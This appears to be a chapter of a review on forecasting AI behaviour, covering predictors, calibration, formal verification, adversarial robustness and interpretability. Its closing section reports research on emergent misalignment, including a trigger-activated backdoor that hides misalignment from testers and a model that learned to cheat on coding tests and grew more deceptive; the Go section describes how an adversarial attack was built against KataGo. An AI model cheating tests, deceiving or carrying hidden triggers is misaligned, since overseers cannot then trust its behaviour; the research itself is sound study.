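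Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of whether language models fail on questions that people find hard, has since led an attempt to predict individual answers. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each question demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales they wrote that run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

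A language model scored 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a separate predictor of whether the model would succeed on a question. The predictors used the question's scores and a measure of how hard its answer was to guess. Training took about four seconds on a laptop processor. The researchers compared these predictors with two that used the text of the question. One was a version of the language model LLaMA whose extra training took 300 hours on a graphics processor, and the other used averages of numerical codes for the words.

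| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA with extra training | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The figures are AUCs, averaged over the 15 models and weighted toward the more accurate ones. All three predictors did well on familiar tasks. On benchmarks they had never seen, the demand scores kept most of their predictive power, while the word codes became useless. The decline was larger for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the demand-based AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the predictor does worse on new material mainly because its training questions left out many combinations of demands. They add that few of the questions were hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong. *Nature* published a version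 of the paper in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

The scales draw on human psychology, so defenders of humanlike generalization might take this as partial support. If human categories of difficulty predict a model's failures, those failures do seem to have something in common with ours. But the predictor learned from test records how much each demand affected each model's performance, so it could work equally well for a model that was excellent at logic and very poor at understanding other minds. That combination would mislead a user who expected the model to have humanlike abilities.

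### Learning to read a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out things that influenced the answer, such as a hint from the user. Reading it as we would read a colleague's notes can therefore lead to wrong predictions about the model. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster to use the text without assuming that it means what it appears to mean.

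After seeing one run of the target model, the forecaster had to estimate how likely the model was to give the same answer again and how much removing each part of the question would change the answer. It did not have to predict whether the answer was right. To get training data, the researchers ran the target, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version. The forecaster began as a copy of the target.

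Levy and colleagues compared the trained forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without special training. They scored forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the cases in the right order and 0 if the forecast order is unrelated to the actual one. For repeated answers, the trained forecaster scored 0.57, while the other two models scored about 0.31. For the effect of removing part of the question, the other two models did nearly as well as the forecaster, scoring 0.67 and 0.69 to its 0.73. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the other models' estimated computing power.

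The result changes when the forecaster faces unfamiliar material. The three datasets contain factual claims to check against Wikipedia, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. The researchers trained the forecaster on two of them, tested it on the third, and tested it again after some training on the third.

| Forecast | Dataset | Before training on this dataset | After | Better of the two readers |
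|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer again | Factual claims | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| | Logic puzzles | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| | Word problems | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Effect of removing a part | Factual claims | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| | Logic puzzles | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Word problems | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The forecaster did worse than both readers in five of the six comparisons before it was trained on the new dataset, and better than both in five of the six afterwards. The change was smaller when it went from other kinds of factual claims to claims about numbers, and there it did better than both readers without further training.

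This is some of the best evidence for the defenders' view of unfamiliar conditions. A specialist that had learned the target's habits lost its advantage on new material, where general knowledge and a plain reading of the text were more useful. But the readers were powerful language models, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would do. Levy and colleagues think broader training might help the forecaster generalize, but they did not test it on very different tasks.

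### Forecasting goals from training history

These forecasters all need answers from a trained system. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use only a system's training history to predict what it will pursue. They trained 298 agents in small mazes using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Each agent earned its reward by reaching an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents again with a different goal.

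The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. With 24 objects there were 276 pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. Training did not determine whether an agent rewarded for reaching red crosses should choose a black cross or a red plus sign.

The forecasting method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning. In that model, an animal learns only to the extent that a reward surprises it. If a rat has already learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone later added to the light. Brown and Young similarly assume that each color and shape adds to an object's value, and that training raises the goal's value until it reaches a target level. If the agent already values crosses, a new goal that is also a cross starts with a value close to the target, so training adds little value to its color.

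For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains fully on a goal *g*, the value of another object *x* is

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{k(x, g)}{k(g, g)}$$

Here *k* measures how similar two objects are to the agents, and 1/τ is the target level. Brown and Young estimated both from the agents' choices. If the goal is a red cross, their estimates give the black cross a value of 1.43 × 8.65/12.57 ≈ 0.99 and the red plus sign a value of 1.43 × 3.66/12.57 ≈ 0.42. The probability of reaching the black cross first is then

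$$\frac{e^{0.99}}{1 + e^{0.99} + e^{0.42}} \approx 0.52$$

The red plus sign gets 29%, and the remaining 19% is the chance that the agent reaches neither. This simplified calculation predicts that shape will matter more than color, which is what the researchers generally found.

The researchers scored the forecasts with a penalty that is zero for a perfect match with the observed choices. Giving all three outcomes equal probability scored 0.368, and their method scored 0.153 on training histories they had not used to fit it. When they fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it scored 0.185 on agents with two, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. The method also correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.7% of pairs that weren't close to a tie, but that figure comes from the same agents they used to fit it.

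An agent's whole history mattered, since a version of the method given only the latest goal did worse on unseen histories, scoring 0.207. The order of the goals mattered less than one might expect from the theory. A version that left out the order scored 0.155, almost as well as the full method.

The forecaster in this study needed results from similar agents to predict an agent's goals, but it did not need to test the agent itself, and the agent did not have to be humanlike. The setting was very simple, with one type of network and a few colors and shapes. A language model's training contains far more features than anyone could list, so it is unclear whether the same approach could predict its goals.

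### Using the system's own confidence

A system can also predict its own accuracy by attaching a confidence to each answer. This helps users who have no test records, provided the confidence is calibrated. Suppose that in fog, a classifier reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. A user who relies on the 90% figure will have an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

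Good calibration on familiar data often doesn't carry over to unfamiliar data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several methods for estimating uncertainty on increasingly altered pictures. Calibration generally got worse as the alterations grew. Adjusting a network's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary pictures worked well on those pictures but much less well on strongly altered ones.

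Ensembles performed best. An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points, whose forecasts are averaged. Training leads the networks to similar answers on familiar inputs but leaves them freer to differ on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can signal an unfamiliar input. This signal is imperfect because networks that share a shortcut, such as recognizing road signs by their poles, can all confidently give the same wrong answer.

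If a network is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Baek and colleagues found that the two differed by an average of 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 13.3 points on tumor slides from the new hospital, even though they used the better of the original and adjusted confidence.

A separate predictor may be better calibrated. We can check this by grouping its forecasts by probability and comparing each group's forecasts with the actual success rate. For the predictor that Zhou and colleagues trained on demand scores, the average gap was 1.1 points on familiar tasks, 2.2 on new tasks and 3.7 on new benchmarks. For LLaMA with extra training, the gap rose from 4.3 to 12.1 points. Both were less well calibrated on unfamiliar material, but the demand-based predictor stayed accurate enough to be useful.

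Language models' own confidence seems to be a weaker guide to their behavior. In the study by Levy and colleagues, the probability that OLMo gave to the words of its final answer had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with how often it repeated that answer. When they asked OLMo to read its own reasoning and estimate how often it would repeat the answer, it scored 0.16 at best. The forecaster that scored 0.57 started as a copy of the same network, so a system's output can contain information about its future behavior that the system fails to report when asked.

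Good confidence estimates also let a system *abstain*, or decline to answer when it is too unsure. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 60% confidence. If it is calibrated, it will make 30 + 160 = 190 errors. Declining the 400 less certain questions reduces the errors to 30. But if conditions change and only 80% of the confident answers are right, the system will make 120 errors under the same rule, while still showing users 95% confidence on every answer.

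### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. It works with any classifier, however inaccurate or unlike a person.

Suppose we want the set to contain the right label 90% of the time, and we have 999 labeled pictures that the classifier did not see in training. We score each picture as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the right label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. We then take the 900th smallest score as the threshold. In general, for *n* pictures and an allowed error rate α, we take the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.

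If the 900th score is 0.85, the set for a new picture includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the classifier gives 50% to lion, 30% to tiger and less than 15% to every other label, the set is {lion, tiger}.

To prove this, we add the new picture's score to the others, making 1,000. If the new picture is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every order of the 1,000 pictures was equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of falling at or below the threshold, in which case the set contains the right label. (Ties can only raise this chance.) The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but its sets are larger and less useful.

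The 90% is an average over all pictures, so the sets may contain the right label less often for some kinds of picture. For example, if 90% of the pictures show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, the sets could contain the right label 95% of the time for daytime scenes and only 45% of the time for night scenes, and the average would still be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. If the system then moved to a job where half the scenes were at night, the sets would contain the right label only 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 70% of the time, even though no new kind of picture had appeared.

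The new pictures are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If we know the new mix, we can restore the guarantee by giving the old night scenes more weight when we set the threshold. This won't work for a kind of scene that is missing from the 999 pictures, because there are no scores to weight.

### Forecasters have to generalize too

All of these methods can forecast systems that don't generalize like people, so the evidence that humanlike generalization isn't necessary for predictability extends beyond simple devices such as calculators. But a forecaster that learns from data can itself fail outside its training distribution. The predictor that used averaged word codes had an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks but 0.40 on new benchmarks, which is worse than chance.

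Predicting a network's accuracy may still be easier than doing the network's task. Forecasters don't have to recognize tumors to predict its average accuracy at a new hospital, and they can sometimes check beforehand whether their method applies, as Baek and colleagues do with unlabeled slides. A pedestrian who meets a robotaxi in a scene nobody has recorded can't make such a check and must still rely on intuition about drivers.

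## Formal guarantees and superhuman systems under attack

A forecaster that learns from past results can fail on unfamiliar inputs. A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody has tested. The system doesn't have to generalize like a person, but someone has to write a *formal specification*, a statement of the required behavior precise enough to use in a proof. "Avoid collisions" is too vague, but "never report a clear path when another aircraft is close and directly ahead" becomes precise once we put numbers on "close" and "directly ahead".

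### Proving a property of a neural network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives five numbers that describe the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

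Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover every case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks instead.

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything except the ReLUs is linear, and computers can solve large systems of linear equations and inequalities quickly. The verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

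A toy network shows how this works. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one hidden unit computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, but this only proves that the sum can't exceed 2. We get a tighter bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the second unit gives zero and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit gives zero and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all the infinitely many inputs in the range, so the property holds for every one of them.

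An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting every one could produce 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Reluplex splits a ReLU only when simpler adjustments fail, and it calculates bounds that rule out many cases at once. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for these bounds to settle the rest.

They proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also proved for 41 networks that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold. These 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, and the program timed out on the other four networks.

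Another property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks violated this seemingly commonsense property. Katz and colleagues report that the behavior later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. The verifier showed that the networks conflicted with the specification, but people had to decide which was wrong.

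### What today's verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers on problems from many fields. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of less than two minutes each. The winner of the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like the toy proof, it calculates bounds and, when they are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

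The table shows how the winner did on five sets of problems. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
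| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but it uses operations that verifiers handle well, and some of its problems let an attacker change only a few pixels. The transformers use more complicated operations, and the winning verifier settled only 61.5% of their problems, even though each color value could change by just one level out of 255. These transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

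Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be a real advance, but the score can't confirm it, because the problem set's designers removed pictures for which they could find an attack. A program that always output "proved" would have got the same score.

The road-sign results show that high accuracy doesn't imply robustness. One of these networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, yet verifiers found small changes that cause errors for most of the verification problems and didn't prove any of the problems safe.

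Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers at each step, so a network's actual answer can differ from the calculated one when two scores are almost equal. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they couldn't guarantee every result was correct because they used rounded arithmetic themselves.

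The competition also shows how much accuracy developers may have to give up for proofs. Six of its image classifiers were trained to improve *certified robustness*, a mathematical guarantee that an output will stay the same for any input change within a stated range. One of them labeled 83.5% of small test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2 levels per color value would alter the correct answer. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, labeled only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% had proofs covering changes of that size.

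A forecaster who knows which 66% of the test pictures have one of these proofs can predict success on them with certainty, however an attacker alters them within the limit. If the forecaster gives the rest a 50% chance, the expected Brier score is 0.34 × 0.25 = 0.085. Test records can't provide this certainty about an attack that nobody has tried, and the guarantees of conformal prediction only hold on average over similar inputs. But the classifier is less accurate than the best ordinary networks, which are right on nearly all such pictures.

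### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* provides guarantees for networks that are too large to split into cases. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, presents the best-known form of the method. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often.

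Suppose that color values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and the network answers "stop sign" for at least a share *p* = 90% of noisy copies. "Stop sign" then stays the most common answer if an attacker moves the picture by less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$$

Here Φ⁻¹ gives the probit, and distance is the L2 distance, the square-root measure that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used for changes to photographs.

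The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small. The share of "stop sign" answers falls fastest if a flat boundary separates them from the other answers and the attacker moves the picture straight toward it. After a move of distance *d*, the share is then Φ(1.28 − *d*/0.5), which is 74% at a distance of 0.32 and 50% at 0.64. The share falls no faster with any other boundary, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the network works internally.

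In practice, the program has to estimate the 90% from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong.

A radius of 0.64 is small. A photograph of the usual size has 150,528 color values, and raising each by one level out of 255 moves the image by about 1.5. The changes that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used to alter people's answers measured up to 30. The smoothed classifier may well classify a slightly brighter picture correctly, but the guarantee doesn't cover that change, and it doesn't cover a rotated sign or fog either.

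A guaranteed answer can also be wrong. If the network labels a road sign "birdhouse" on 90% of noisy copies, we can prove that it will keep answering "birdhouse" when the picture changes slightly. Developers can check the network's answers on test pictures whose correct labels they know, but a user with a new picture knows only that the answer is stable.

### Human judgment in the specification

The rule that small changes to an input must not alter its label is stated mathematically, but it assumes that people would still see the same thing. If a small change makes everyone see an 8 instead of a 3, the classifier should change its answer.

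Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a model that is too sensitive and changes its answer when people see no difference. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues exploited the opposite fault, *excessive invariance*, in which a model keeps its answer although people now see a different object. They made small changes to pictures of handwritten digits that altered which digit people saw, while staying within the limits where the models were provably robust. They also found that training models to resist ordinary adversarial examples made excessive invariance worse.

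Suppose two pictures are within the certified range of each other, and people call one a 3 and the other an 8. A model that provably gives the same answer everywhere in the range must be wrong about at least one of them. In an extreme case, if an attacker may change every pixel by up to half the distance from black to white, any picture can become plain gray. A classifier that is provably robust to this must give every picture the same label, which makes it perfectly predictable but useless.

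The same difficulty arises with language. The sentence classifiers in the verification competition must recognize, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Their designers reworded each sentence in ways meant to keep its meaning and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it. The classifier failed somewhere in 662 of 1,080 boxes. But the failure may be at a point that doesn't correspond to any real sentence, and some sentences with the same meaning may lie outside the box. Any proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies its numbers.

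This partly supports the case for humanlike generalization. If the right answer is whatever people see, a correct specification has to follow human perception, and a system that meets it will agree with people on the inputs the specification covers. But the system doesn't have to copy human errors, and not all specifications rely on perception. The ACAS Xu properties, for example, come from expectations about flight, and people could write them without considering what an aircraft looks like.

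### Guaranteed Safe AI

Katz and colleagues proved facts about the networks' scores, which is different from proving that aircraft won't collide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to prove claims about a system's effects on the world. The method combines a safety specification and a verifier with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier must produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

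For collision avoidance, the world model would describe how quickly aircraft turn, how inaccurate their sensors can be, and what the other pilot might do. The specification might limit the chance of a collision to one in a billion per encounter. If a real pilot did something the model left out, the proof would no longer apply.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a model of the world rather than the world itself, and that biology and human society are too complex to model in enough detail. An engineer can describe the flight of two drones quite well with a few equations, but nobody can do this for the effects of a chatbot's advice to millions of people.

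*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* holds that full verification is no longer feasible for many AI systems, especially general-purpose ones, and that we want such systems to produce things we couldn't have produced ourselves. One of its examples is a marketing speech that should be original, persuasive and free of offensive content. Nobody can specify the right speech in advance, and even "offensive" depends on the audience. The paper suggests predicting where a system will succeed instead of proving that it always will.

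Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that they only need to describe the harms to rule out, not everything that counts as good behavior. This works well when the harm is physical and easy to measure. A warehouse robot might do thousands of jobs, and the rule "never move faster than walking pace within two meters of a person" applies to all of them. It works less well for deception or bad advice, because whether a sentence is misleading depends on what the reader already believes. The critics therefore seem right about open-ended conversation, at least for now, but their objection is much weaker for narrow machines.

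The shortage of experts who can write proofs may be less of an obstacle than it was. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote most of Vibecheck, the verifier that finished second in the 2026 competition, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, and the organizers found no incorrect answers. People needn't trust an AI's reasoning if it also supplies a proof that a simple program can check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Requiring them would help with verifiers' mistakes, but not with a specification that leaves out an important harm.

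### Superhuman robustness

A system that nobody can prove safe might still become so good that its failures hardly matter. Image models have made some progress toward this. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, the best models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy ones. Those alterations followed fixed procedures, but it is harder to withstand an attacker who chooses each change to cause an error.

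In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far developers can improve on this test. They used the CIFAR-10 pictures, which the best ordinary classifiers label almost perfectly. Their best classifier labeled 74% of the pictures correctly under attack, a record at the time. Based on networks of different sizes, they predicted that more computing power and data would raise this figure only slowly, until it leveled off at about 90%.

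They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their classifier. From this small study, they estimated that people would score only about 90% on the full test, because some attacks had changed the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. To score 100%, a classifier would have to keep answering "cat" when people could no longer see a cat, which is the fault Tramèr and colleagues described. Part of the gap between the classifier's 74% and a perfect score therefore comes from the test itself.

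The classifier still scores about 16 percentage points below people, and that gap consists of real errors. A model can thus be better than people at handling random noise but worse when an attacker picks the changes. Even if a classifier matched people at 90%, that would show humanlike accuracy for only one kind of small change. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested often disagreed with people on other pictures.

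### How an amateur beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and can capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo and learned from its wins and losses. It eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

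Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it had found a situation that KataGo misjudges. The adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late, and loses the whole ring at once.

People could copy this method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023. A forecaster who relied on the program's record and gave it a 99% chance of winning each game would have had a Brier score of about 0.91. A forecaster who knew that the attack worked 14 times in 15 would have scored about 0.06.

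The attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. Like image classifiers that fail on the same pictures, these programs shared a weakness that strong human players would not be expected to have. This supports the defenders' point that errors unlike human ones can surprise even experts who have watched a system succeed for years. But the error was regular enough for a person to learn and exploit, so it became predictable once researchers found it.

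In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend Go AIs against the attack. These were training on hand-made positions that contained the attack, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different network design. Some defenses stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on surrounding a ring.

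The defenses failed, but a forecaster could still have used the first attack to anticipate the general type of the next successful one, though its details were hard to predict. For someone who has to rely on such a system, knowing that it mishandles rings may be more useful than being told that the latest version has fixed the problem.

A superhuman system can be predictable under ordinary conditions even where researchers have not mapped its limits. KataGo's record is an excellent guide to how it will do against people who play ordinary Go, and a robotaxi's crash record is a good guide to ordinary trips. These records become misleading when an opponent can choose situations that were rare in the past, or when conditions change enough to produce such situations by accident. In those cases, the forecaster needs to know where the system fails, which average performance doesn't show.

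Go also shows that an exact specification isn't enough for a guarantee. Its rules determine who has won every game, so KataGo's goal is unambiguous. But the board has more possible positions than any computer could check, and no verifier can prove that KataGo will always play a winning position correctly. Users of a defended version have to rely on nobody having beaten it yet, and in Tseng's tests the researchers beat it each time they trained a new adversary.

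## Predicting generalization from a model's internals

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by searching for games it would lose. Another way to find weaknesses is to examine how a system produces its answers. An engineer who knows that a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow around them can predict, without testing such a picture, that it will label a husky in snow "wolf". This prediction doesn't require the classifier to classify animals the way people do. If this worked in general, understanding a system's mechanism could replace humanlike generalization as a basis for prediction.

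### Explanations of image classifiers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether explanations help ordinary people predict a classifier's answers. The explanations were heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without heatmaps. While studying, some participants saw one of six kinds of heatmap, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier.

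The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and used three tasks. The first was a real version of the snow example, with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. It misclassified half of the pictures, so knowing what a wolf looks like was not enough to predict its answers. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that most people can't tell apart. The third, an ordinary ImageNet network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers were again wrong. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds. Guessing would give 50%.

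| Task | No heatmap | Most useful heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% |

The husky result is good evidence that predictability doesn't require humanlike generalization. People don't identify wolves by snow, but people with no technical training learned that the model did from fifteen pictures with heatmaps.

None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. If it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, color or outline matters. Heatmaps were less useful in tasks where the highlighted parts of the two categories looked alike, which fits this explanation, but there were only three tasks. Heatmaps that scored well on a standard measure of faithfulness to the classifier were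 no more useful to people, and perhaps less useful.

The fox task is closest to the problem users of a general-purpose system face, because its errors had no single obvious cause. The 2026 tests by Colin, Oliver and Serre suggest that newer networks may be harder still.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known surprises in how language models generalize come from *fine-tuning*, or further training a finished model on a small set of examples. They include *emergent misalignment*, the broad malice that Marks and colleagues discuss in models trained to write insecure code. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Li, Dai and colleagues write in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that Betley's team discovered it by accident.

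*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in control experiments, the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented insecure code as educational. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, in which the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

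Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers to questions in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct answers did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning, without showing the model any examples, also caused misalignment.

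The rate of misaligned answers depends on the training data, the questions and the grader. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) collected eight answers to each of 168 questions outside the training topic. The misalignment rate was 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 27.3% after bad sports advice and 34.5% after bad financial advice. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored a single set of answers with different grading programs and cutoffs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

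### What changed inside the models

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's *activations*, the lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each list down into a few patterns from a dictionary of about 2.1 million. Each pattern is called a *feature*, and researchers can guess its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most.

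The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They added each one to the original model's activations, which is called *steering*, to see whether the model would give malicious answers. Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the top one, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

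Most of this explains the behavior after the fact, because the researchers used the behavior they were looking for to choose the features. In one experiment that came closer to a forecast, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share that were bad. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic-persona feature was already much more active at 5%, when the test score was still zero, so someone monitoring it would have been warned of a problem that the test didn't detect.

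In another case, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. So a feature found through one kind of misbehavior may help detect another.

These warnings still come after training has changed the model, and someone has to know which feature to watch. When Wang and colleagues ranked features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features were among the top 100, where an auditor reading the list might have noticed them. The researchers acknowledge that their case was easy, with blatant misbehavior and brief fine-tuning, and that they don't know whether the method would reveal misbehavior nobody had foreseen.

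*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a simpler tool that doesn't require a dictionary of features. As Li and colleagues describe the method, researchers record a model's activations when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be kind, then subtract one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. Chen's team found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model along such directions, and argued that this could account for emergent misalignment. The method takes little compute, but researchers must first name the trait they are worried about.

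### Alien or humanlike?

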